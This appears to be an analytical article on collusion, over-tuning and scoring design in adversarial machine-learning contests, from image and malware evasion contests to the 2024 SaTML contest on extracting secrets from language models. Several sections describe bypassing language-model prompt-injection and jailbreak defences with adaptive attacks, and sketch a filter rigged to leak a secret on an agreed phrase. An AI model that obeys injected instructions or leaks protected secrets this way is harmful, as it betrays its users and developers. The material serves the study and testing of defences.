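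The runner-up's method had a similar history. Iyswim's defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so that an attacker could not know exactly what the classifier would receive. Its makers considered an attack optimised over many of these random patterns but dismissed it as computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that such an attack bypassed the defence by optimising each image over the whole range of random changes instead of a few fixed ones.

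The contest had tested defences only against attackers who had no access to them, and its scores may have been fair for that case. But as a general measure of robustness, 0.953 was wrong by far more than the few thousandths that a colluding attack could add.

### Wrong lessons about methods

Researchers also use contest results to decide which methods to develop. The 2017 rules required teams to publish their code, and Sharma and colleagues describe how entrants in the 2018 contest built directly on it. Their own team began with TSAIL's winning attack, cut the number of steps to meet a stricter time limit, and came seventh in a development round. They then switched to iwiwi's approach, which took almost no computing time during the contest because a neural network trained beforehand produced the alterations directly. With it they fooled TSAIL's 2017 defence on every development image, and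 they won the non-targeted track.

In 2017, iwiwi scored only 0.0127 below the winner. Two helpers working for toshi_k could in principle have pushed iwiwi down to fifth, out of the group invited to speak. No one can know whether Sharma's team would still have noticed iwiwi's method, but a small change in the ranking can affect which ideas other researchers pick up.

The targeted track shows that the mix of entries can mislead readers without any secret agreement. TSAIL's targeted images did not transfer, so the team aimed them at public classifiers that many defenders were likely to use. The attack's score depended heavily on how many defenders had built on those classifiers. If a group had entered more defences built on them, the attack would have appeared stronger, and a reader might have concluded that targeted attacks on unknown models were becoming practical.

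The false lesson would be worse with a defence that fails on cue. Other researchers would study how the winning attack altered images, even though its extra points had come from the signal. If they copied the method for a new contest, they would not get those points without the partner defence. By contrast, TSAIL's non-targeted attack kept much of its strength in Sharma and colleagues' tests, where it fooled a newer classifier on 92.9% of images, although that classifier was not among the attack's eight models.

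## When is an attack built for one defence fair, and when is it collusion?

Researchers who test defences recommend building attacks for the particular defence under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines such an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is final, using knowledge of how it works. The only limit is the threat model, the agreed description of what an attacker may know and do. If the defenders then change their design, the attackers have to adapt again.

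Contests may rule out attacks built for one defence. In a 2017 contest, attackers had to fool what Kurakin and colleagues called an "unknown classifier", so an attack computed from one defence's private weights would have been unfair, though it would have been good practice in a research paper.

The two positions are compatible because they serve different purposes. A researcher testing a defence wants to know whether anyone can break it, so it hardly matters who does or how they learned to. A contest also ranks the attackers, and the ranking means little unless they all worked from the same information. The 2017 threat model excluded knowledge of the defences, so an attacker who had it was outside the limits set by the definition of an adaptive attack.

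A contest can allow adaptive attacks and still ensure equal treatment if it gives every attacker the same access to the defences. Brendel and colleagues let attackers query individual models for this reason, and Brown and colleagues proposed publishing every defence. In a 2024 contest, defenders wrote prompts and filters to stop a language model from revealing a secret. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes the contest's reconnaissance phase, in which attackers could try anything against any defence before the scored attempts began. The defences stayed the same between the two phases, so what attackers learned remained useful.

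### Access, motive and public knowledge

One can judge whether an attack on a particular defence was fair by asking whether all attackers had the same access to the defence, whether the defenders wanted the attack to succeed or fail, and whether the attackers relied on public knowledge. Some answers may suggest that the attack was fair while others suggest collusion.

An attacker who steals a defence's weights has unequal access and private knowledge, but this is cheating without collusion because the defenders didn't want it to happen. If a contest publishes all its models and one defender has trained a classifier to fail on a secret signal, every attacker can download the same weights, but only the defender's partner knows the signal. This is collusion because the partner has private knowledge and the defender wants the classifier to fail. An attack that spares a friend's published classifier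 needs no special access or private information about the model, and differs from a fair attack only in its makers' intent.

A defender can help attackers without colluding. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences, whose makers had all either released their source code or supplied it on request. Sharing the code made it easier for others to find their mistakes. A colluding defender helps one attacker and withholds that help from the others.

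Motive is the hardest of these to establish, because both teams can claim that a strange result was an accident. Organisers know what access they gave and can often check whether a method or model was public.

### Three borderline cases

**Computing an attack on published models.** The runner-up in 2017, iyswim, placed random resizing and padding in front of a public classifier. TSAIL, Sangxia and iwiwi all included that classifier among the models they used to compute their attacks, which gave them white-box access to most of iyswim's defence. This was fair, because any attacker could download the classifier, and iyswim had chosen to build on it. The team kept the resizing and padding secret from attackers until the contest was over.

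Researchers encourage defenders to attack their own defences during development. *The Attacker Moves Second* advises this because defenders are often in the best position to find weaknesses in their own work. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who finished fourth in the 2017 defence track, attacked his own defence, which smoothed each image before passing it to four public classifiers. In one of his tests, an attack computed on those four classifiers fooled them every time without smoothing and 39% of the time with it. He noted that this was not quite a white-box test, because the attack took no account of the smoothing. Other contestants developed smoother alterations that fooled defences of this kind on up to 50–60% of images.

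Fairness becomes hard to judge when a team enters both an attack and a defence, because it can build the attack using a defence that no other attacker has seen. One useful test is whether the team would have built the same attack if its defence had not been in the contest. A team might want to use a private defence anyway, as another difficult target for checking whether its attack works in general. But adding the defence's weights to the attack to score points against that one defence is collusion, even though nobody outside the team is involved.

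Suppose an attacking team and a defending team secretly exchange unfinished programs, and each uses the other's to improve its own. If they then enter the improved programs in the contest, the exchange meets the definition of collusion, because each team has practised against an opponent that its rivals could not see. This is true even though neither team wants to lose or plants a signal, and even if the defenders end up with a better classifier. The exchange would be fair if the teams published the drafts for everyone. Practising against an attack that nobody enters in the contest is less serious, and closer to private coaching.

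The organisers of a secure-programming contest worried about a similar exchange, in which two teams of builders might hold their own informal rounds of breaking and fixing before submitting their code (*Build It, Break It, Fix It*, 2016). The organisers could look for copied code but were unsure how to detect private feedback.

### How a defence can fit known attacks without a deal

A defence can fit an attack closely even when their makers have never been in contact. Brown and colleagues showed this with a worthless defence they wrote for their contest's warm-up round, in which entrants had to classify pictures of birds and bicycles. The round used three attacks that everyone knew in advance. Two of them altered pixels, and the third rotated and shifted the picture. The defence was only a few lines of code, and it stopped the two pixel attacks in different ways.

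One of these attacks used only the model's decisions. Such an attack starts with a picture that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small steps, checking after each step that the answer is still wrong. The picture ends up moving along the boundary between "bird" and "bicycle". The defence's random noise changes with every query, so the model can label the same picture near the boundary "bird" on one query and "bicycle" on the next, and the attack can no longer determine which side the picture is on.

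The other pixel attack, called SPSA, used the model's confidence. It changes the picture slightly in a random direction v, then by the same amount δ in the opposite direction, and compares the results. If f is the model's confidence in the correct label, it estimates the slope in that direction as

[f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)] / 2δ.

An attacker can tell from confidences of 0.93 and 0.91 which way to change the picture. If the defence rounds both to 1, the attacker can no longer tell. Kurakin and colleagues call this gradient masking. It disables the attacker's search but leaves the boundary between the categories roughly where it was, so a different kind of search can still find adversarial pictures.

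The trick did not work on the rotations and shifts, because that attack tries many of them and keeps any that succeed. It does not use the model to guide its search.

Nobody behaved unfairly here, since the attacks were public and their makers did not want to spare anyone. A defence could still have earned a perfect result against the pixel attacks without being any harder to fool. Brown and colleagues expected many entrants to over-fit to the fixed attacks unintentionally, which was one reason they planned a contest with live attackers. Organisers can block particular tricks. AIcrowd's rules for the 2018 contest, for example, excluded random noise by requiring every classifier to give the same decision each time it was shown the same image.

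Careful researchers over-tune too. Tramèr and colleagues report that by 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. They examined 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had gone through such tests, and still greatly reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of an undefended or baseline model. Often the defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking how it should change for theirs. Some had also trained their models on adversarial examples from weak attacks, and those models were less robust than ordinary adversarial training would have made them.

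### Twelve language-model defences under adaptive attack

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions repeated the exercise for language models in October 2025. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they tested 12 defences against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that the model reads while working for the user. Most of the defences' makers had reported attack success rates near zero.

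The team used automated attackers that proposed a text, observed how the defended system responded, and revised the text. It tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an assistant can send emails or change files. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which the assistant carried out the attacker's instructions. All the figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro except those for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a specially trained model.

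| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the untrusted text and tells the model not to obey instructions in it | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a separate classifier | 15% | 90% |
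| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary screening service | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a harmless request and compares the actions | 0% | 89% |

The fixed-attack figures come from the team's own tests. They depend on the model as well as the defence. With a more resistant model, Spotlighting let through only 1% of the fixed attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark.

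The other four defences did no better. Attackers succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a protective instruction tuned on known jailbreaks, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist them. They also succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ, which also relies on training. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of hidden instructions. Its makers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the attackers got past it every time and had the model perform their chosen task with over 80% accuracy.

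These attacks were fair by the standards above, because the automated attackers for the four defences in the last paragraph received the methods section of the paper describing each defence, which anyone can read. Such knowledge can raise an attack's success rate. In a test of MELON on Meta's Llama 3.3 model, the attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker had no information about the defence and in 95% when it knew the paper and the implementation.

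Adaptive attacks succeeded less often against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini than against the other models, with rates between 47% and 81% across the defences, although the researchers expected a larger budget to raise them. They left out designs in which the assistant fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attack could not succeed against them in most of the scenarios. PIGuard did relatively well as a defence, but with it switched on, Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%.

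### The human contest

The same researchers invited people to attack AgentDojo systems in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for the winner. More than 500 people took part in 40 challenges. They did not know whether a defence was in place, but they could enter a text, watch the assistant respond and try again. A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so contestants had a reason to keep shortening it.

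Contestants beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, so much of the human advantage came from having many people try. Most single attempts failed, and no more than 2.4% of submissions against the MELON defence worked on any one of the six models in the contest. A defence can therefore stop the great majority of attempts and still be beaten by a persistent group.

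Later work has found smaller losses of protection, and some defences that still work. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. The attacks' average success rate across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones on one small model, and rose by 11.5 percentage points on another. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which used an automated attack that needs few resources, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on one model but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Some of the ten defences in that study did give protection, especially those that rely on the design of the whole system. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive testing a prerequisite for credible claims about the safety of language models.

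### What collusion adds

Ordinary over-tuning can distort a measurement far more than collusion does. PIGuard's failure rate on Gemini rose from 0% to 71% when the attackers adapted, whereas one colluding attack in the 2017 contest could have changed a defence's average score by less than one percentage point. Over-tuning also requires no dishonesty, since defenders may believe they have tested their work well.

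Colluders know that their result is misleading, because they arranged it, and they have to hide the arrangement. A reader of a research paper can see which attacks the defenders tried and can try others, but a contest's published results would not mention a secret signal or an exchange of drafts. The benefits of collusion are also less evenly spread than those of over-tuning. All defenders can prepare for well-known attacks, so over-tuning tends to raise many scores at once, though some entrants will gain more than others. A friendly attack raises one defence's score, and an honest team may lose its place as a result.

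New adaptive attacks can correct some of the damage afterwards. They would lower the score of a defence that a friendly attacker had spared, just as they would lower the score of an over-tuned one. But they would not correct the score of an attack that had gained points from a defence built to fail. To do that, the organisers would have to identify the partner's defence and leave it out.

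## What have contest rules said about collusion?

Organisers need a rule to cite if they want to exclude a defence that was built to fail. The organisers of a 2024 contest on language models explicitly banned cooperation between attacking and defending teams. The organisers of an earlier malware contest took almost the opposite approach, telling contestants that entering a defence would improve their chances as attackers. Published accounts of the 2017 image contest and Amazon's tournament cover eligibility and scoring, but do not settle whether the full terms of either had a clause on collusion.

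### The 2017 image contest

The organisers' paper on the NIPS 2017 contest describes the limits on alterations and running time, the isolation of the programs and the scoring. It mentions no rule against writing an attack for one particular defence, or a classifier meant to lose to one particular attack, and none about second accounts or private sharing of code. Contestants entered through Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, which had separate pages for each of the three tracks. Kaggle's rules and discussion pages for the tracks were unavailable for checking, so they may have contained clauses that no other account mentions.

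A team could enter both attacks and defences, as TSAIL did when it won all three tracks. Two other contestants wrote programs for all three and released the code as *pytorch nips2017 adversarial*. A team's attack was probably scored against its own defence, since the scoring formulas make no exception for that case.

The organisers relied partly on the contest's design, which kept attackers from seeing or querying the defences. A defender who gave an attacker a model's weights would have defeated the purpose of this design, even if no written rule forbade it. But the design did not prevent a defender from submitting a model made to fail on a signal agreed with an attacker.

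A rule against colluding defences would have needed careful wording, because honest defences also treated some attacks differently from others. The contestant toshi-k explains in *kaggle nips 2017 adversarial attack* that their entry, which came 23rd, switched between two defences according to statistics computed over a whole batch of images. According to AIcrowd, the organisers of the 2018 follow-up ruled out this technique by requiring classifiers to keep no memory and handle one image at a time. A colluding classifier could have met that requirement and still checked each image for a signal.

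### Malware detectors and their attackers

Microsoft and several security companies ran the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition. Defenders entered classifiers for recognising malicious Windows programs. Attackers altered malicious programs so that the classifiers would label them harmless, and the altered programs still had to work. The first contest, in 2019, had only attackers, who could see all three of the models they had to evade.

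In 2020, according to Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020), contestants could also enter defences, and the attack track became black-box. Attackers could submit a file and learn only whether a model had flagged it. The defence track closed on 23 July and the attack track opened on 6 August, so a team that had entered a defence already knew how one of the targets worked when the attacks began.

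SECRET (2020), a research team at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, entered both tracks and later described how the contest worked. Attackers received 50 malicious files and had to get each one past three models. They earned a point each time a file evaded a model, provided that the file still behaved as before when the organisers ran it in an isolated test environment, so the maximum was 150 points. Ties went to the team that had sent the fewest queries to the models.

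One of the three models was a sample from the organisers, which everyone could study. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) explains that the other two came from contestants and were known only to their makers. CUJO AI, a security company that helped to run the contest, reports that about 60 people registered but only two valid defences were submitted. To qualify, a defence had to flag fewer than 1% of harmless programs, miss fewer than 10% of malicious ones and answer within five seconds. A team from the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany entered one defence. SECRET entered the other, so it could earn a third of the available attack points by evading its own classifier.

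SECRET first attacked the organisers' model, which it knew how to evade from the year before, and then its own. "We knew a lot about our model, so it was easy," its members write. Their classifier judged a program partly by the names of the functions and libraries it imports. They added imports that are common in harmless programs, and that the altered program never used, until the classifier labelled it harmless. The Braunschweig model took more work, because SECRET's files evaded it only some of the time and the team had to guess why from which ones got through. SECRET earned all 150 points and came first in the attack track, and its classifier came second in the defence track.

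Owning one of the models also helped SECRET with the tie-break, because it could test altered files against that model on its own computers as often as it liked without sending queries to the contest.

The private knowledge may not have decided the result, because SECRET also evaded the other two models with every file. Contestants had also been told about the method, since the organisers had recommended unused imports to them, according to CUJO AI. SECRET's advantage was knowing beforehand that the method would work against one of the models.

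A colluding team would seek the same advantage, but SECRET's case differs from collusion in its openness. The organisers knew who had made the model and accepted the points, and the team published its method within weeks of the contest. Its classifier was also a serious entry. Attackers evaded it 165 times, compared with 65 for the Braunschweig model and 270 for the organisers' sample. The published totals don't show how many of the 165 came from SECRET's own attack.

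CUJO AI's organiser encouraged attackers to build defences too, reminding contestants that anyone who entered a defence in 2021 would have better chances in the attack track. The organisers had hoped for more than two defences.

Six contestants' models qualified the next year. Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of SECRET won both malware tracks, and Alejandro Mosquera came second in both. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) says this was no coincidence and that knowing their own defences gave the contestants "a slight edge". The winning attackers scored 196 evasions. Each of the top contestants had at least 25 files that evaded all six models, so at least 25 of the winners' evasions must have been against their own model.

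Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) announced another track of the same contest, in which attackers had to evade phishing detectors. CUJO AI built those detectors, so the attackers had no defending contestants to collude with in this way.

Microsoft's 2020 announcement contains no rule against cooperation between teams, though it did require winners to publish their methods. According to Microsoft's code repositories, *2020 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition* and *2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition* (2021), contestants in both years also had to accept terms of service on the contest's website. Those terms may have covered cooperation and set a penalty for it, but their wording is unknown.

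The one reported correction to the results was due to a software fault, not cooperation. In 2020 the organisers first declared another contestant, Ryan Reeves, the winner of the attack track because he had used fewer queries than SECRET. They then found that the fault had caused every file submitted in the last five days to be accepted, even those that crashed. After the correction SECRET came first, and CUJO AI writes that everyone accepted the new result.

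A secret deal could have affected the results much more in this contest than in the 2017 image contest. One defence accounted for a third of the points an attacker could score in 2020 and a sixth in 2021, compared with less than a hundredth in 2017. The defence ranking was just as vulnerable, because only five people evaded any model in 2020. If one of them had agreed not to attack a friend's model, the friend would have faced much less opposition. SECRET questioned how representative the defence results were, since they depended on how good the attackers were.

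### A ban on cooperation

The SaTML capture-the-flag contest took place in early 2024 as part of IEEE SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The rules on its official website prohibited collaboration between teams, "including between distinct teams in the Attack and Defense track". No other contest with both attackers and defenders is known to have had a rule that explicitly mentions collaboration between them.

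The rule is broader than a ban on collusion as defined here, because two teams that openly helped each other would have broken it even if neither gained anything. It is also narrower in one way, because it covers only distinct teams. The organisers dealt separately with teams that entered as both attacker and defender, by giving them no points for breaking their own defences.

In an email to contestants, *Scoring rules, start time of the Evaluation phase, and other information* (2024), SaTML's organisers encouraged people to share useful tools, such as a spreadsheet template that one contestant had made, but not exact attack methods or secrets. Five days later, in a second email, *Slight scoring change, other reminders* (2024), they told teams not to share chats or secrets with one another. This ban is missing from the rules printed in the organisers' paper, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from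 the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*.

Defenders in the contest had to stop a language model from revealing a six-character secret made up of letters and digits. They could write instructions for the model, a Python program that edited its replies, and a prompt for a language model that then edited them again. Each of the three could be at most 512 characters long. A team could enter one defence for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and one for Meta's Llama 2.

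The defence phase ended on 24 January 2024. Attackers could practise on every defence from 27 January, and their attempts counted from 4 February to 3 March. Of the 163 teams that registered, 39 submitted a total of 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44 of these after checking that the models still answered ordinary questions properly. Of the 65 teams that attacked, 35 extracted at least one secret, and together they broke every defence at least once.

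**How the scoring worked.** An attacking team's score for one defence was

(max(0, 1050 − 50c) + b) × 0.85ⁿ,

where c is the number of chats the team opened with that defence, b is a bonus of up to 200 points for being early, and n is the number of teams that extracted the secret. A team had ten guesses per defence and scored nothing if it used them all without success. Defences were worth less as more teams broke them. A team that needed one chat and earned the full bonus would end up with 1,020 points if nobody else broke the defence, but only about 47 if 20 teams did. Private help from a strong defender was therefore worth far more than help from a weak one.

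The organisers ranked defending teams by how many attacking teams had broken their better defence. An attacking team scored zero on its own defences, which put teams with two defences at a disadvantage because they could score on only 42 of the 44 defences. The organisers corrected this after the scored phase had begun by deciding to count only each team's best 42 results (SaTML, *TogetherAI API, updates on scoreboard, and minor scoring issue*, 2024).

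SECRET would have gained no points from its own model under these rules. Building a defence still taught contestants something about attacking, because many assumed that other teams would build similar defences, and the organisers found that they were right. Two teams won prizes for both attack and defence. WreckTheLine came first in attack and third in defence, and Hestia did the reverse. Each broke every defence except its own two, according to SaTML's *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (2024).

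WreckTheLine and a team called FZI tied for third place in defence, with six teams having broken WreckTheLine's better defence and six having broken FZI's. WreckTheLine won the $500 prize on a tie-break. It was one of the six teams that had broken FZI's defence, and if it had failed, FZI would have finished ahead of it. A team that both attacks and defends has a good reason to attack its rivals' defences as hard as it can, which is what organisers want from attackers.

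FZI would also have gained that place if any other attacker who broke its defence had agreed to hold back. Nothing suggests that anyone made or sought such an agreement. It would have required no leak or signal. Giving zero for a team's own pairings does not prevent such an agreement, and only the ban on collaboration covers it.

**Penalties and enforcement.** The website states no penalty for breaking the ban, but the organisers reserved the right to disqualify defences that went against the goal of the contest. They had already excluded one design through a clarification. According to SaTML's *Rules clarification and cash prize increase* (2023), a defence could not pass the conversation to the second model and let that model answer, because this would keep the secret out of the conversation.

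The organisers also took three defences offline for about a day to change them. They had mistakenly told a few teams in private that replies entirely in capital letters were allowed, and apologised for not keeping all such discussion public. They reported no case of collaboration between teams.

### What a random secret prevents

The organisers assigned each defence a random secret for the scored phase. Defenders wrote their instructions and filters without knowing the secret, so they could not tell it to a friend. Attackers were also very unlikely to guess it. With capital letters, small letters and digits there are 62⁶ possible secrets, or nearly 57 billion, so ten random guesses would have about a 1 in 5.7 billion chance of success.

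A defender could still tell a friend on an attacking team how the defence worked. All three prize-winning defence teams had planted false secrets in their instructions, and an attacker who knew which were false would not waste guesses on them. Such a tip would have saved time and some scored chats, but other teams could learn the same thing fairly, because every attacker had a week of unscored practice against the same defences, with different secrets. WreckTheLine recognised the false secrets without help because the same strings kept coming back whatever it asked.

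A defence designed to fail on a signal from the attacker would have been a more serious problem. The Python filter received the true secret as an input so that it could delete the secret from the model's replies. A colluding defender could have written the filter to print the secret instead whenever the attacker's message contained an agreed phrase. This would have worked for any secret, and practice would not have helped other attackers unless they happened on the phrase.

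Such a filter would have broken the rules even without the ban on collaboration. The organisers wrote that "the filters' sole purpose is to defend against attacks", and they prohibited code that was deliberately hard to read. The 512-character limit and the manual review left a contestant few places to hide an exception in the code. The same review would have covered the written instructions to the model, but an exception there could have looked more like ordinary text.

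The random secret gave less protection once the scored phase had started, because every attacker was trying to extract the same secret from a given defence. The first team to succeed could pass the six-character secret to another team. The second team had to name a chat as evidence, but the organisers found that contestants sometimes extracted a secret in one chat and opened an empty one to submit it. A team that received a secret from a friend could therefore have submitted it with an empty chat and claimed 1,000 points, plus any bonus and before the reduction for other successful teams. The organisers' reminder about sharing secrets covered this kind of deal between attackers. They could have made a shared secret useless by generating a different one for each attacking team.

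### One role for each team

In Amazon's 2025 tournament, each university team either attacked or defended, so no team faced its own entry. This removed the advantage that SECRET had and prevented any team from tuning its own attack and defense programs to each other. Amazon planned to give each team only one role again in 2026.

Two teams could still make a deal. Amazon's full terms may prohibit such deals, but it is unknown whether they do, whether there is a penalty, or whether any such rule has been enforced.

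Assigning each team one role also leaves open whether a person can belong to two teams. Under the *Competition Rules* of Anti-BAD, another machine-learning security contest, each person may join only one team, team members must certify that they are not part of several submissions, and a violation disqualifies all the teams involved. That penalty would deter a defender from sacrificing an entry to help a friend, because the friend would be disqualified too. But the rule depends on people telling the truth about who they are. Slany and Kienreich, who entered programs in the prisoner's dilemma tournament under the name of an invented student, could easily have signed a second certificate in that name.

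### The rules compared

In the table, "unknown" means that the contest's full terms were unavailable, so a rule may have existed.

| Contest | Could one team play both sides? | Did its own pairings count? | Rule on cooperation between teams | Penalty | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | Yes | Probably | Unknown; none in the organisers' description | Unknown | None reported |
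| Evasion Competition 2020 | Yes | Yes | Unknown; none in Microsoft's announcement | Unknown | Attack ranking corrected after a software fault; nothing on cooperation |
| Evasion Competition 2021 | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | None reported |
| SaTML 2024 | Yes, with up to two defences | No, they scored zero | Banned, including between attacking and defending teams | None stated for collaboration; disqualification for improper defences | Three defences changed for another reason; no collaboration case reported |
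| Amazon Nova AI Challenge 2025 | No | A team had none | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

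## Can scoring be designed so that collusion does not pay?

A ban on cooperation works only if the organisers detect violations. Scoring can deter collusion without detection if no favour between an attacker and a defender gives the pair a net gain. Organisers have used or proposed several designs that meet this condition for some favours, but every design that let outside teams enter on both sides left at least one favour that could benefit the pair.

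### Points that pass from one side to the other

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* argues that the scoring of a secure-programming contest, run three times in 2015, gives opponents no reason to help each other. The contest has three phases of about two weeks each. Building teams write a program to the organisers' specification, such as an art gallery's event log that nobody can read or alter without a secret token. Breaking teams then download all the programs, including the source code, and submit test cases that make them fail. In the last phase, the builders can fix the faults.

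A builder earns M points for each required correctness test and up to M for each performance test. It then loses points for every distinct fault a breaker finds, and the breaker gains the same number.

| Fault | Points the builder loses and the breaker gains |
|---|---|
| Wrong output | M/2 |
| Crash that violates memory safety | M |
| Breach of security | 2M |

If N breaking teams find the same fault, each gets 1/N of the points. The scoring is therefore zero-sum, meaning one side's gain always equals the other's loss. According to the paper, "neither have incentive to assist one another", because a builder who reveals a fault loses points and a breaker who keeps quiet about one forgoes points.

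Zero-sum scoring would remove the incentive to collude if teams only wanted points, but they also want prizes. The contest ranks builders and breakers separately and gives prizes to the top teams in each ranking. The larger 2015 contest, held in spring, had 61 building teams. A team in 40th place loses no prize by falling to 50th, so it can leave a security hole in its program and tell a friend among the breakers where to look. The friend can earn up to 4M points this way, since the organisers counted at most one breach of privacy and one of integrity against each program. The non-targeted track of the 2017 image contest had the same weakness, since its points were also zero-sum.

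Publishing the source code makes a planted vulnerability less valuable, because any other breaker may find it and take a share of the points. The organisers excluded programs whose authors had deliberately made the code hard to read.

A builder can also help a breaker without planting faults, by skipping repairs. Several test cases may expose the same fault, and the organisers treated them as duplicates only if a single repair corrected them all. Without that repair, each test case kept its full value. In spring 2015, about 9,500 test cases passed the automatic check. Builders fixed 2,252 of them with 375 repairs, about six per repair, and left over 7,000 unrepaired. The organisers had noticed that teams with no chance of a prize sometimes skipped the final repair phase, which raised the breakers' scores. A builder who skipped it to help a friend would have looked the same as these teams.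 Rival breakers would also have kept their points for duplicates, but the friend could have known where to find the most faults.

Breakers can do less to help builders. A breaker with no hope of a prize can stay silent about a fault in a friend's submission, but the spring contest had 65 breaking teams, and the silence doesn't help the friend if any other team reports the fault.

To persuade more builders to make repairs, the organisers suggested giving every participant a prize in proportion to their score. This would also make collusion much less attractive. Suppose that each point is worth the same amount of money, r, on both sides. If a builder plants a fault worth P points and N breakers find it, including the friend, the colluding pair's combined gain is

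rP/N − rP.

The pair breaks even if the friend alone finds the fault, and loses money otherwise. If the friend stays silent about a fault, the pair at best breaks even, and loses money if someone else reports it. The calculation fails if a score of zero or less earns nothing, because a builder whose score is already that low could then give away points without losing money. It also leaves out the reputation that comes with first place, which may be worth more than the money.

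### Scoring only against the top five

The Adversarial Vision Challenge of 2018 made it harder for a weak entry to raise another team's score. Its organisers scored each attack against the five best defences, and each defence against the five best attacks, partly to save computing time. Brendel and colleagues estimated that running 100 attacks against 100 defences on 200 images could have taken 925 days on a single graphics processor. Their method, which eliminated half of the entries after each short test, needed at most 82 days.

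The attacks in this contest had no fixed epsilon. An attacker looked for the smallest alteration that changed the classifier's answer. The organisers measured its size by the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Let s be an original image, ŝ the altered image that attack a produces against defence m, and d(s, ŝ) the distance between them. The scores are

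defence score = median over images s of [ min over the top five attacks a of d(s, ŝ) ]

attack score = median of d(s, ŝ) over all images s and the top five defences m.

Defenders want a high score and attackers want a low one. The organisers record a distance of zero when a defence mislabels the original image. When an attack fails, they record the distance from the original to a plain grey image.

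**How much one friend can do.** More than 350 people entered the defence track, so a sacrificial defence would have had to beat almost all of them to reach the top five. Once there, it would have counted for a fifth of an attack's results, compared with less than a hundredth in 2017. The median limits the damage from a single such defence but not from several. If j of the five defences give way to a friend's attack after a negligible alteration, the attack's score becomes the distance below which a share F of its results on the honest defences fall, where

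j/5 + (1 − j/5) · F = 1/2.

| Colluding defences in the top five | Attack's score, as a percentile of its distances on the honest defences |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50th |
| 1 | 37.5th |
| 2 | 16.7th |
| 3 or more | Close to zero |

The practical effect depends on how widely the distances vary. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* lists the five best scores as 1.600, 1.639, 2.124, 2.224 and 2.293. If an attack's distances were spread evenly from zero to twice their median, one colluding defence would cut the attack's score by a quarter. The third-placed attack would then have scored 1.593 and taken first place.

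The alteration could be negligible. The images had 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values. An attack could embed a 40-part signal by changing at most 40 of those values, each by one step out of 255. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the altered image would be at a distance of at most 0.025 from the original.

**Why collusion tends to undo itself.** A defence that gives way to one of the top five attacks also damages its own score. Only the smallest distance on each image counts, so if the colluding attack succeeds with a tiny perturbation on every image, the defence's median is close to zero. The defence then drops out of the top five and can no longer help any attack. If the attack was in the top five only because of that help, it drops out too, which would let the defence back in. Brendel and colleagues mention that the scores and the choice of the top five depend on each other, but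 not how they would have resolved such a loop.

A colluding pair loses more than it gains if the defence deliberately fails on only some images. If the defence fails at the attack's signal on a tenth of the images, its score falls from the 50th to the 44th percentile of its distances on the other images, while the attack's score moves only from the 50th to the 49th.

Sparing a friend's defence is no better. If the attack finds nothing against that defence, a fifth of the attack's distances become very large, and its score worsens, rising to the 62.5th percentile of the remaining distances. The defence gains only on images where the friend's attack would have found the smallest alteration. With five equally good attacks, that is about one image in five, and even there the second-best attack limits the gain.

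A defence could still have helped an attack by letting it do exactly as well on each image as the best of the other top attacks. This would not have changed the smallest distance, so the defence's score would have stayed the same. The partners would have had to estimate that distance in advance, for example by running a strong attack of their own.

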